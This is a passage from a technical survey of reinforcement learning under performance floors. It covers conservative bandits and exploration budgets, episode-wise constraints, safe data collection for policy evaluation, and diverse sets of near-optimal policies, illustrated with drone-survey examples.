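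Even so, the 90/10 drone reaches 900 square kilometres on only 58 per cent of flights. If the operator wanted it to reach 900 on at least 95 per cent of flights, the drone could choose East with probability 0.94 every hour, which would reach the target on 96 per cent. The policy's entropy would fall from 0.469 to 0.327 bits an hour.

### Making a single run reach a threshold

A drone that tracked how much it had already surveyed could do better. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) maximizes the probability that a run's return reaches a threshold by adding to the state the return the agent still needs.

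For example, suppose a drone has two hours to survey land. In each hour it can take a safe route, which surveys 4 square kilometres, or a risky one, which surveys 10 in clear weather and 0 in fog, with equal probability. The risky route averages 5, so a drone that maximizes average return takes it twice. It then averages 10 square kilometres in total but has only a 75 per cent chance of surveying at least 8. Taking the safe route twice always surveys 8.

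The best choice in the second hour depends on what happened in the first. If the threshold is 10 and the first hour brought nothing, only the risky route can still succeed. If the threshold is 14 and the first hour brought 10, the safe route guarantees success. A policy based only on the drone's position can't take the first hour's result into account.

Let $q^*(s,a,\rho)$ be the greatest probability of earning at least $\rho$ more after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Without discounting,

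$$q^*(s,a,\rho) = \sum_{s',r} P(s',r|s,a)\, \max_{a'} q^*(s',a',\rho - r).$$

If rewards are never negative, the probability is 1 once $\rho$ reaches zero and 0 if the run ends before then. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the threshold and nothing otherwise, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve it.

Farhi's general equation also has a discount factor in front of the sum. With discounted returns, the remaining amount would have to be $(\rho - r)/\gamma$ instead, so the equation gives the true probability only for $\gamma = 1$. The application to route planning is unaffected because it has no discounting. Its state is the driver's location and the remaining time, and the route most likely to arrive on time may take longer on average.

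For the two-hour drone, the highest possible probability of success is 100 per cent for thresholds up to 8, 75 per cent up to 10, 50 per cent up to 14 and 25 per cent up to 20. Farhi uses the term "price of reliability" for the probability lost by raising the threshold.

Farhi doesn't try to make the behaviour varied, but once the remaining return is part of the state, the probability of success is an expected return, so a designer can use it as the floor in the convex program for maximum entropy. The agent could then act more randomly whenever it was ahead. If the threshold is 8 and the first hour brings 10, the drone can toss a coin to choose its second route without reducing its chance of success. The program becomes much larger, though, with up to 100 times as many states if the remaining return can take 100 values.

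### Building a budget with a baseline policy

These floors apply to a policy whose returns the designer can calculate or has already learned. An agent still learning with a multiplier method can spend long periods below the floor. Conservative exploration avoids this by starting from a baseline policy known to perform acceptably.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly faces the same choice and its actions don't change any state. In the paper's example, a company wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time. The total return after every round must therefore be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned, with $\alpha = 0.1$. A larger $\alpha$ tolerates larger losses and so lets the agent explore more (*Conservative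 Contextual Linear Bandits*, 2016).

Each episode has four steps:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a policy to try.
2. The agent adds up its return so far and a pessimistic estimate of what the proposed policy will earn.
3. If the total is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned over the same number of episodes, the agent runs the proposed policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.
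4. The agent updates its estimates with the new data.

Suppose the baseline returns 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The floor rises by 9 per episode, so each baseline episode adds 1 to the budget. A proposed policy might return 0, so after $n$ baseline episodes the agent can try it only if

$$10n + 0 \ge 9(n+1),$$

which means $n \ge 9$. Nine baseline episodes must come first. In general, the number is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 4 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 99 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

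If the trial returns 0, the budget is empty and the agent needs nine more baseline episodes before another trial. If it returns 6, the agent needs only three. If it returns 9 or more, the agent can try the policy again immediately, and it won't need the baseline again as long as the returns stay at that level.

Du, Wang and Huang (2020) use this worst-case rule in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. They count the rewards actually received and assume the next trial will give none. Since the baseline gives a known, constant reward, the total never falls below the floor. Wu and colleagues instead use lower confidence limits on each action's average reward. Their guarantee holds with high probability and applies to these averages, so bad luck can still push the company's actual revenue below the floor.

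### What the floor costs in learning speed

Researchers measure this loss by regret, the total return an agent gives up compared with always using the best policy. Wu and colleagues first consider a simple method in which the agent runs the baseline until it has earned enough reward above the floor to cover all possible losses from later exploration. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is 20.

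The budget rule is much cheaper because the agent starts exploring as soon as it can afford one trial. Over $n$ rounds with $K$ alternatives to the baseline, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret without a floor, and the second is the price of the floor. The price hardly grows with $n$ because the agent soon stops trying bad actions, and good ones add to the budget. For their own rule, Du and colleagues proved that the extra regret doesn't grow with $n$ at all.

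Wu and colleagues proved that every algorithm that meets the floor has a regret of at least about $K/(51\,\alpha\mu_0)$ in some problem, even if the floor applies only to the total at the end.

In practice, much of the extra regret comes from checking the floor too pessimistically. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of the rule that used the true average rewards and so could check the floor exactly. It had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no floor, while the realistic version had much more. They therefore replaced the lower limits on past averages with the rewards actually received, minus an allowance for luck. When the preferred action fails the test, their algorithm also looks for another promising action that passes before returning to the baseline. Checking the floor only at fixed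 intervals reduced regret further, because the agent had time to recover from bad trials.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much a floor increases regret for learners that choose two items at a time and learn which one people prefer. The learner with the floor had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained learner in one comparison and 2.69 times in another. Never exploring led to 3.5 and 2.47 times the regret of the learner with the floor. In the second comparison, the unconstrained learner was below the required level for about the first 190 rounds. The learner with the floor always earned at least 1.4 per cent more than the baseline, although the floor allowed it to earn less than the baseline. It was therefore more cautious than necessary, which probably accounts for some of its extra regret.

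### Why states make the budget harder to manage

Running the baseline always adds to the budget in a bandit, but in an MDP, exploration can leave the drone far from its usual area, and the baseline then earns less until the drone has flown back. A policy can also look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the agent can't recover its losses.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) applies the floor to the expected total return of the particular sequence of policies that the agent has run. A floor on each policy's long-run average reward would ignore poor returns in its first steps. A floor on the rewards actually received would be too strict, because even the optimal policy can have bad luck. (Du and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the baseline gives a known reward, but in an MDP the baseline can have bad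 luck too.) Averaging over every way in which learning might have gone is no use, since the agent sees only one of them.

Their algorithm keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data so far. It finds the policy that does best under the most favourable model, then estimates that policy's return under the least favourable one. It lowers this estimate to allow for starting in a bad state. If the lowered estimate still meets the floor, the agent runs the new policy. Otherwise, it runs the baseline. Data from baseline episodes also improve the models.

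The guarantee assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state and that the baseline's average reward is known. With high probability, the agent then stays above the floor at every step, and its regret over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the same order as without a floor. However, the agent may have to run the baseline for on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps. In tasks with fixed-length episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

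The bound for endless tasks also depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another. That time can be far longer than a sensible policy needs, for example if one possible policy makes the drone hover almost all the time. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether this dependence is unavoidable.

In 2020 they tested the algorithm on a simulated warehouse over 70,000 steps. It never fell below the floor, while the same algorithm without a floor often did in the first 15,000 steps. A stricter floor made the agent follow the baseline for longer. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603, so each step spent following the baseline lost only about 6 per cent of the achievable reward. The loss would be larger with a worse baseline.

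### A floor in every episode

A cumulative floor allows the agent to build up surplus reward over nine episodes and lose it all in the tenth. That may be acceptable for a website, but not if each episode treats a different patient. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives every episode its own exploration budget. Its algorithm overrides the exploring policy when necessary and varies when it explores, so that it learns about all parts of the problem. In simulations of sepsis and HIV treatment, it learned while performing well compared with the baseline for every patient.

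*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the strictest version, which requires each action to earn at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline reward for that round. The agent can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a worse action, but it can still learn if similar actions earn similar rewards, since it can then try actions close to the baseline.

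*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected return to reach the floor in every episode, with high probability. Its method, StepMix, first finds an optimistic policy, which would be best if all uncertain estimates turned out well. It then builds candidate policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. The agent picks the earliest-switching candidate whose pessimistic return estimate still meets the floor, and mixes it with the candidate that switches one step earlier.

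Suppose the pessimistic returns of these two candidates are 10 and 5, and the floor is 9. The agent can use the riskier one with probability

$$\frac{10 - 9}{10 - 5} = 0.2,$$

because $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$. If the riskier candidate might return 0, the probability falls to 0.1. The budget rule also allows one such trial in ten episodes, but only after nine baseline episodes, whereas StepMix can explore with a 10 per cent chance from the first episode in which its estimates are good enough.

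A floor that holds in every episode is therefore a floor on an average. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for a simpler method, EpsMix, which chooses at random between the baseline and the optimistic policy before each episode. The chosen policy may be below the floor, like the policy that returns 0 in the mixing example. StepMix also chooses at random, but between two policies that differ at only one step.

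With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of StepMix is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2} + \frac{S}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the best policy and the baseline, $\kappa$ is the gap between the baseline and the floor, and logarithmic factors are left out. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a baseline strictly above the floor. The first term, the only one that grows with $K$, is the same as for the best methods without a floor.

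The fixed term for the floor can still be large. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, $\Delta_0 = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, it exceeds the first term until about 140 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case bounds, and learning can be much faster. In small random problems with five states, StepMix and EpsMix reached the best policy without breaking the floor, though a higher floor delayed them.

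### Whether a floor can block the experience an agent needs

Wu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which an agent can't explore because it might lose too much, but has to explore to do well later. If the agent can reach a better policy only by first accepting low returns, a floor might prevent it from ever finding that policy.

The regret bounds resolve this objection when the agent can recover from a bad trial and has enough time. Under a cumulative floor with positive $\alpha$, every baseline episode adds to the budget, so the budget eventually covers any trial with a limited loss, and the floor only delays that trial.

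The delay can be long. In the earlier example with ten junctions, a drone that turns at random finds the survey site on one flight in 1,024. If its baseline returns 10 and failed searches return 0, a floor with $\alpha = 0.1$ allows one search in ten flights, so finding the site takes 10,240 flights on average, or 102,400 with $\alpha = 0.01$. The additive bounds are consistent with these delays because they compare total losses over a period long enough for the searches to succeed. The bounds also apply to algorithms that search systematically, which need far fewer trials than random turning.

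The answer fails if the slack is too small for the time available. With a baseline return of 10, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,000 episodes, the whole budget is 10, which is only enough for one episode with zero return. It also fails if a single mistake is irreversible, such as crashing a drone, because saved return can't undo the damage. The theorems assume that episodes restart or that the agent can always reach every state again, which rules out irreversible mistakes.

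An algorithm can also be too cautious when the floor leaves room to explore. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, the older method OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so its regret grew at a constant rate. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, note that if the baseline is already optimal and $\alpha$ is small enough, their test never allows exploration. This loses nothing unless the environment later changes.

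A baseline that varies its own actions makes the problem easier. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) assumes that the baseline takes each action some of the time, so the agent learns about the alternatives even while following it. The agent can then keep its total expected loss within a bound that grows only logarithmically, roughly doubling between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds. A loss limited to a fixed fraction of the baseline's reward could grow a thousandfold over the same period. A maximum-entropy policy that meets the floor would be a natural baseline. The 90/10 drone, for example, would notice a flood in the West without using any budget.

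Low regret doesn't imply varied behaviour, since a low-regret agent stops exploring once it has found the best policy. The budget rule could add variety by alternating between the baseline and a highly random policy, but this is inefficient. If the two-state drone stays over East for four days and flies completely at random on the fifth, it averages 9 square kilometres an hour and 0.2 bits of action entropy an hour. The 90/10 policy has the same average coverage with 0.469 bits an hour.

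## Collecting data with one safe policy or with several

An agent that must stay above a performance floor while it collects data can run one randomized policy, such as the 90/10 policy of the two-state drone, or divide its runs among several policies that each meet the floor. The better choice depends on what the data are for, such as estimating the reward of every action, estimating the return of one particular policy, or finding which of many untested policies are good enough to run next.

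### A single logging policy

Companies that test web pages or advertisements often collect data with one fixed policy, the logging policy, and analyse it afterwards. A policy that adapts after every visitor needs more computing infrastructure and collects little data on actions that do badly at first. If the logging policy must earn at least 95 per cent of what the current production policy earns, companies commonly use the production policy for 95 per cent of visitors and a random action for the rest. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) showed that mixing in uniformly random actions is generally not the best use of the permitted loss.

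They consider actions whose average rewards are unknown numbers between 0 and 1. After $n$ visitors, the confidence interval for the reward of action $a$ has a width roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\,\pi(a)}$, so the widest interval belongs to the action that the policy takes least often. The problem is therefore

$$\min_\pi \max_a \frac{1}{\pi(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \ge c \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, r(a) \;\text{ for every possible } r,$$

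where $\pi_0$ is the production policy and $c$ is the share of its reward that the company wants to keep.

A company that knows nothing about the rewards must allow for only one action earning anything, so the logging policy must take each action with at least $c$ times the production policy's probability. Zhu and Kveton proved that water-filling is the best method under these minimums. It gives every action its minimum, then adds the remaining probability to the least likely action until it matches the next one. It then raises those two together, and continues until no probability remains.

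In their example, the production policy takes three actions with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, and $c$ is 0.8. The minimum probabilities are 8, 24 and 48 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent to distribute.

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Production policy 80% of the time, random otherwise | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| Most random mixture that still meets the floor | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
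| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

Water-filling collects 77 per cent more data on the least-tried action than the common practice. It also produces the maximum-entropy policy for these minimums, because moving a little probability from a more likely action to a less likely one always raises entropy, and any such move from the water-filled policy would violate a minimum.

The two aims diverge once the company knows something about the rewards. If earlier experiments provide an interval for each action's reward, the logging policy can take some actions less often than the minimum, provided it makes up for the lost reward with other actions. To check that the policy meets the floor, one assumes the lowest plausible reward for each action it takes more often than the minimum, and the highest for each action it takes less often. Zhu and Kveton turn this into a linear program.

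In the example with three routes that survey 10, 9 and 0 square kilometres, suppose the intervals are so narrow that the yields are practically known. With a floor of 9, a policy can fly every route at least 9 per cent of the time, but no more than that. The ε-greedy policy reaches this limit, while the maximum-entropy policy flies the useless route only 6 per cent of the time. The ε-greedy policy is much less varied, but it is the better choice here for estimating every route's yield equally well.

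With thousands of actions, even a uniform policy tries each one too rarely. Zhu and Kveton therefore also consider rewards that depend linearly on known features of the actions, so that data on one action help to estimate the others, and they call this version of their method SafeOD. In a small test with two actions, the production policy took the better one 80 per cent of the time and $c$ was 0.9. SafeOD chose probabilities of 33 and 67 per cent, while the usual mixture gave 23 and 77. The mixture's widest interval was 20 per cent wider than SafeOD's, and it would need 43 per cent more data to match it. When the production policy favoured the worse action, SafeOD gave both actions equal probability, because any shift towards the better action raised the reward. The mixture's probabilities were still 23 and 77 per cent.

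The experiments also included 50 random problems with 100 actions and a test with images of handwritten digits. A design without a floor gave the narrowest intervals but often earned too little reward. The mixture always earned enough but gave the widest intervals, and picking the action that looked best in its data lost the most reward. On the digits, SafeOD came close to the design without a floor, so little information was lost by imposing the floor in that test.

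### Collecting data to evaluate one policy

Suppose the operator only wants to know how well one target policy would do. With no floor, the most efficient data-collecting policy takes each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi(a)\sigma(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the target policy's probability of taking that action and $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of its reward. So even without a floor, running the target policy itself isn't the most efficient method.

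For example, a target policy might fly two routes equally often, with yields that have standard deviations of 1 and 4 square kilometres. Flying them equally often during data collection gives an estimate with a variance of $8.5/n$ after $n$ flights. Flying the second route four times as often as the first reduces this to $6.25/n$, so the operator needs 26 per cent fewer flights for the same variance. This second data-collection policy has less entropy, 0.72 bits instead of 1, because it flies the first route less often, as that route's yield takes fewer flights to estimate.

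Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, extend this to MDPs with a floor. Without the floor, the best data-collecting policy $b$ would satisfy

$$b(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s) \sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, M^2(s')},$$

where $M(s')$ measures how much the later choices from $s'$ contribute to the error. An action therefore deserves more trials if its own reward is noisy or if it leads to states where rewards are noisy. This formula is exact when only one sequence of actions leads to each state, so that the states form a tree.

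The floor is the cumulative one from conservative exploration, a share $1-\alpha$ of what a known baseline policy would have earned so far. Mukherjee and colleagues allow the floor to apply to a separate safety value instead of the reward. Before each episode, their algorithm computes a budget from a pessimistic estimate of the total so far, and then chooses one of three policies:

1. If the budget is negative, it runs the baseline.
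2. If the budget is not negative and the run is still in its first $\sqrt{K}$ episodes out of $K$, it runs an exploratory policy to learn the safety values.
3. Otherwise, it samples according to the formula above, with estimated variances.

This check is weaker than the budget rule for conservative exploration, which also subtracts the possible loss from the next episode. Here, the budget is zero before the first episode, so the agent can start with an exploratory episode that puts it below the floor. The main theorem bounds how often the estimated budget is negative but doesn't rule it out.

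The floor can also make accurate evaluation impossible in the time available. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this using an example with three actions. The baseline action has a safety value of 0.5, another has $0.5+\alpha$, and the third has 0. The rewards of the first two hardly vary, but those of the third have a variance of 0.25.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the target policy takes all three actions equally often. Without a floor, the best sampling policy would take the third action in 89 per cent of trials. With the floor, the agent can take it in at most a quarter of trials, even if it takes the most valuable action the rest of the time. The mean squared error is then more than three times the lowest possible without the floor, however long the agent collects data.

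For problems without this difficulty, they compare their algorithm with a safe one that knows the variances in advance. The extra error from not knowing the variances shrinks as $n^{-3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the error itself shrinks only as $1/n$, so the extra error becomes negligible by comparison as $n$ grows. They prove this for a tree with known transition probabilities and a known baseline value.

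The algorithm gave more accurate estimates than alternating between the target policy and the baseline on four simulated problems: an 11-action problem, a 30-action problem built from film ratings, a tree with 15 states, and a 4 × 4 grid that the theorem doesn't cover. All the algorithms stayed above the floor, but on the first two problems the competing methods took the safe action more often than necessary.

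### The case for several policies

To improve its behaviour, an agent needs data that can show which of many new policies are good. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, propose collecting it with several different policies, each of which has passed a test against the performance floor. They argue that a single policy explores little because it has to limit its randomness to perform well. But many different policies can perform about equally well, so an agent can explore by running several of them with almost no loss of performance.

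They illustrate this with a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom left to the top right. It can move up, down, left, right or diagonally up and to the right. Nine squares lie outside the top row and the right-hand column. With the best action fixed in every other square, there are $5^9$, or almost two million, deterministic policies. Some pairs of policies that waste a similar number of steps differ in all nine squares. There is less choice near the optimum, and only 64 policies waste no steps.

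This argument is incomplete, because one randomized policy can reproduce the average behaviour of any set. If an agent runs several policies in equal shares, their average occupancy measure is also the occupancy measure of a single policy, with the same return and at least as much action entropy. The 64 best policies in the grid differ only in six squares where two actions are equally good, so one policy that chooses between them with equal probability is just as fast. A set of policies can still be better because it can make the data more useful for judging new policies.

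### Testing a policy without running it

To judge a candidate policy from old data, Cohen and colleagues use importance sampling. Suppose a behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced a run $\tau$ of $T$ steps with return $R(\tau)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The run's contribution to the estimate for the candidate $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is

$$X = R(\tau) \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_1|s_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1|s_1)} \cdots \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_T|s_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_T|s_T)}.$$

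If the candidate is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take the actions in that run, the return counts double. The average of $X$ over many runs equals the candidate's expected return, so the estimate is unbiased.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off, so the test uses a lower confidence limit. With $n$ runs, an average of $\bar X$ and a sample standard deviation of $s$, the limit at confidence $1-\delta$ is

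$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's distribution. The candidate passes if this limit is at or above the floor. The method comes from work on high-confidence off-policy evaluation by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh in 2015.

The test favours candidates that resemble the policy that collected the data. Suppose a drone reaches one junction on each flight. Policy A turns left 90 per cent of the time, policy B turns right 90 per cent of the time, and every flight returns 1. If A collects the data and is also the candidate, every weight is 1 and the variance is zero. If B is the candidate instead, left turns have a weight of 0.11 and right turns a weight of 9. The average is still 1, but it depends on a few flights with large weights.

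| 40 flights collected by | Variance of the estimate for A | Variance of the estimate for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.178 | 0.089 |
| B only | 0.178 | 0 | 0.089 |
| A and B, 20 each | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

With data only from A, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is 1 for A but typically about 0.29 for B. If the floor is 0.4, only A passes. The agent then runs A again, collects the same kind of data and has no better chance of confirming that B meets the floor in the next round. If the agent divides the flights between A and B, the limit is typically about 0.5 for each, so both pass.

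### What the theorems prove

Cohen and colleagues state the general problem for $n$ runs, $m$ safe policies and $r$ candidates. Let $k_i$ be the number of runs with policy $i$, and let $v_j(k)$ be the resulting variance of the estimate for candidate $j$. They want the variances to be as equal as possible, which means minimizing

$$U(k) = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{j=1}^{r} \big| v_j(k) - \bar v(k) \big|,$$

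where $\bar v(k)$ is the average variance. The best allocation depends on the candidates, but the agent learns these only after it has collected the data.

The first theorem therefore concerns the distance from a chosen allocation to the unknown best one, measured by adding up the absolute differences in the number of runs for each policy. An equal split of $n/m$ runs per policy has the smallest worst-case distance, $2n - 2n/m$. Giving all runs to one policy can be as far as $2n$ away. If the agent picks that policy at random, the average distance is $2n - 2n/m$. With 40 runs and four policies, an equal split is at most 60 away, while a single randomly chosen policy is 60 away on average and 80 in the worst case.

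A smaller distance doesn't by itself guarantee more equal variances, but an equal split does make them at least as even as a randomly chosen single policy does on average. The variances are linear in $k$, so $U$ is convex, and its value at an average of allocations is at most the average of its values at those allocations. An equal split is the average of the $m$ allocations that use one policy each.

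The second theorem shows that splitting the runs equally gives the same average variance as running a single randomly chosen policy, as in the table, so splitting doesn't make the estimates more accurate overall. Equal variances help only if the estimates are accurate enough to pass the test. With a floor of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the drone that splits its flights between the policies would typically confirm neither, while the drone that runs only A would still confirm A. The theorems also take the set of safe policies as given, and Cohen and colleagues note that they don't address how to find policies that are both safe and diverse.

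A different weighting would do better than the theorems suggest. Cohen and colleagues divide by each run's probability under the policy that produced it. Dividing instead by its average probability under all the policies in use would reduce the variance in the example from 0.089 to 0.006 for both candidates, because a run that is rare under one policy but common under another would no longer receive a huge weight.

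With this weighting, using several policies can also give lower variance than using one highly random policy. Suppose each flight has ten junctions and the candidate is again A. If half the flights use A and half use B, no weight exceeds 2, so the variance per flight is at most 1. If one policy tosses a fair coin at every junction, the variance per flight is about 140, because it almost never produces the long sequences of left turns that A would.

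### The algorithm and its results

Each round of Diverse Exploration has five steps:

1. Divide the runs equally among the policies that passed the last test. Put a fifth of each policy's runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Compute a lower confidence limit on the returns in the test set. This becomes the floor, so the floor tends to rise as the policies improve.
3. Learn several candidates from the training set. The first uses all the data, and each of the others uses a random resample.
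4. Apply the importance-sampling test to every candidate, with a correction for testing many candidates at once.
5. Replace the current set with the candidates that passed. If none passed, keep the current set.

The fourth step uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. The candidates differ only because of resampling, since the algorithm does not directly reward diversity.

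Cohen and colleagues compared this with safe policy improvement (SPI), which follows the same steps but learns, tests and runs one policy at a time. They used the grid and two standard control problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing upwards. The table gives the total rescaled return over all of training.

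| Task | SPI | Diverse Exploration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 605.0 | 675.6 | 11.7% |
| Mountain Car | 362.0 | 381.3 | 5.3% |
| Acrobot | 417.1 | 430.1 | 3.1% |

On the grid, each round had 40 runs, and the results are averages over 50 repetitions. Diverse Exploration had higher returns than SPI from the seventh round on, finishing at 0.73 compared with 0.65. It confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, while SPI took 22, a difference of 240 runs. It found one in all 50 repetitions, while SPI failed in five. The state-action pairs it visited also had higher entropy. On all three tasks, the share of policies that wrongly passed the test was well below the permitted 5 per cent.

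These 2018 results show that the whole procedure works better than SPI, but not that diverse data are the reason. Diverse Exploration also tests several candidates per round while SPI tests one, so it has more chances of finding a good policy. A version that tested as many candidates but ran only the best one would separate the two effects. Cohen and colleagues didn't compare their set of policies with a single maximum-entropy policy that meets the same floor.

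The candidates were less diverse than the idea suggests, because Cohen and colleagues mixed each one with an earlier behaviour policy to keep the weights manageable. The earlier policy made up 30 per cent of the mixture on the grid and 90 per cent on the other two tasks. Its large share may be one reason why the gains on those two tasks were smaller. With less of the earlier policy, the method still beat SPI but needed many more rounds.

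The safety guarantee is approximate because the t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is close to normally distributed, and a few very large weights often dominate those returns. Cohen and colleagues note that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore called policies that pass the t-test only "semi-safe". In the one-junction example, ten flights with A include no right turn 35 per cent of the time, and the estimate for B is then 0.11 instead of 1. Missing rare large weights makes a candidate look worse than it is, so the test tends to reject good policies more often than it admits bad ones. The low error rates fit this explanation, but they come from three small tasks.

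Cohen and colleagues expect little benefit where good policies are all alike. If an agent on a line can only move left or right and the goal is at one end, every good policy mostly moves towards the goal. They also expect little benefit near the optimum in complex tasks, because fewer policies are good enough. In these cases they expect the method to behave like SPI, so it should perform no worse.

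### Perturbed copies of one policy

In *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods*, Cohen, Qiao and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to neural networks. Policy-gradient methods estimate how the return changes with the network's parameters, then adjust the parameters to increase it. If the data come from nearly identical policies, the errors in their gradient estimates are correlated, and averaging the estimates removes little noise. The 2019 method therefore collects data with 20 or 40 altered copies of the main policy.

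The alterations should make the copies as different from each other as possible while keeping each close to the main policy. For a small change $\varepsilon$ in the parameters, the relative entropy between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac12 \varepsilon^\top F \varepsilon$, where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters. The method uses conjugate changes, which satisfy $\varepsilon_i^\top F \varepsilon_j = 0$ for $i \neq j$. The training algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), already computes conjugate directions for its update, so the copies require little extra computation. The method scales each change until the relative entropy reaches a set radius $\delta$, and it also uses the negative of each change.

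In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with ten runs each, and counted the performance of all the copies as well as the main policy. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the conjugate copies did significantly better than both plain TRPO and random alterations. On Walker, their average was higher, but not significantly. On Hopper, performance fell as the number of copies dropped from 20 to 2 with the amount of data held fixed.

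Their theory doesn't fully explain the advantage over random alterations. If $k$ changes all reach the radius, the sum of the relative entropies over all pairs is, in the same approximation,

$$k^2\delta - \tfrac12 \Big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big)^\top F \Big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big).$$

Both methods include the opposite of every change, so the changes add up to zero and the total is $k^2\delta$ for both. The measured totals were nevertheless higher for the conjugate copies, at 53.5 versus 38.1 on Hopper and 192.5 versus 156.1 on HalfCheetah. That difference must come from something the approximation leaves out, such as random changes that don't quite reach the radius.

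The radius limits how much worse a copy can be than the main policy, but it doesn't set a performance floor, because the permitted copies can get worse if the main policy does. The limit also comes from a bound that depends on the task, and nobody tests the copies' returns before they run.

### Ensembles without a floor

Other methods run several policies to explore faster, but they set no performance floor. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) trains several value estimates on different resamples of the data and follows one of them for a whole episode. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has many agents explore in parallel, each with its own plausible model of the environment, so that they don't all try the same thing. In both cases, an untested policy can get very little reward while it collects data.

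Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, connect such sets with a single maximum-entropy policy. They train numbered policies to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + H(\pi_z(\cdot|s_t)) + \log p(z|s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_z$ is the policy with number $z$ and $p(z|s,a)$ is the probability of guessing that number correctly from one state and action. The second term rewards randomness, and the third rewards behaviour that distinguishes a policy from the others. They show that the optimal policy under an ordinary entropy bonus is nearly a mixture of these policies, but they leave the size of the remaining difference to later work.

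When there is a performance floor, keeping the policies separate lets an operator test each one and run only those that pass. Some members of a mixture may earn too little even if the mixture earns enough on average. The 2019 method doesn't include such a test, but it could supply the diverse candidates that Diverse Exploration obtains only by resampling.

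## Sets of near-optimal policies and robustness to change

A set of different policies that all meet the performance floor is also useful when the environment changes. If a landslide closes the drone's usual route, an operator who already has a good policy for another route can switch to it without retraining. This use calls for maximizing the differences between the stored policies instead of the randomness of a single policy.

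For $n$ policies, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n} \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_i) \ge \alpha J^* \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable expected return and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that every policy must earn. (In conservative exploration, $\alpha$ was the fraction that the agent could lose.)

When the three routes survey 10, 9 and 0 square kilometres and $\alpha = 0.9$, two policies that meet the floor differ most in how often they fly each route if one always flies the first route and the other always flies the second. Both are completely predictable, so a diverse set can consist of policies with no entropy. Neither flies the third route, because a policy that meets the floor can fly it on at most 10 per cent of flights.

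### How DOMiNO rewards difference

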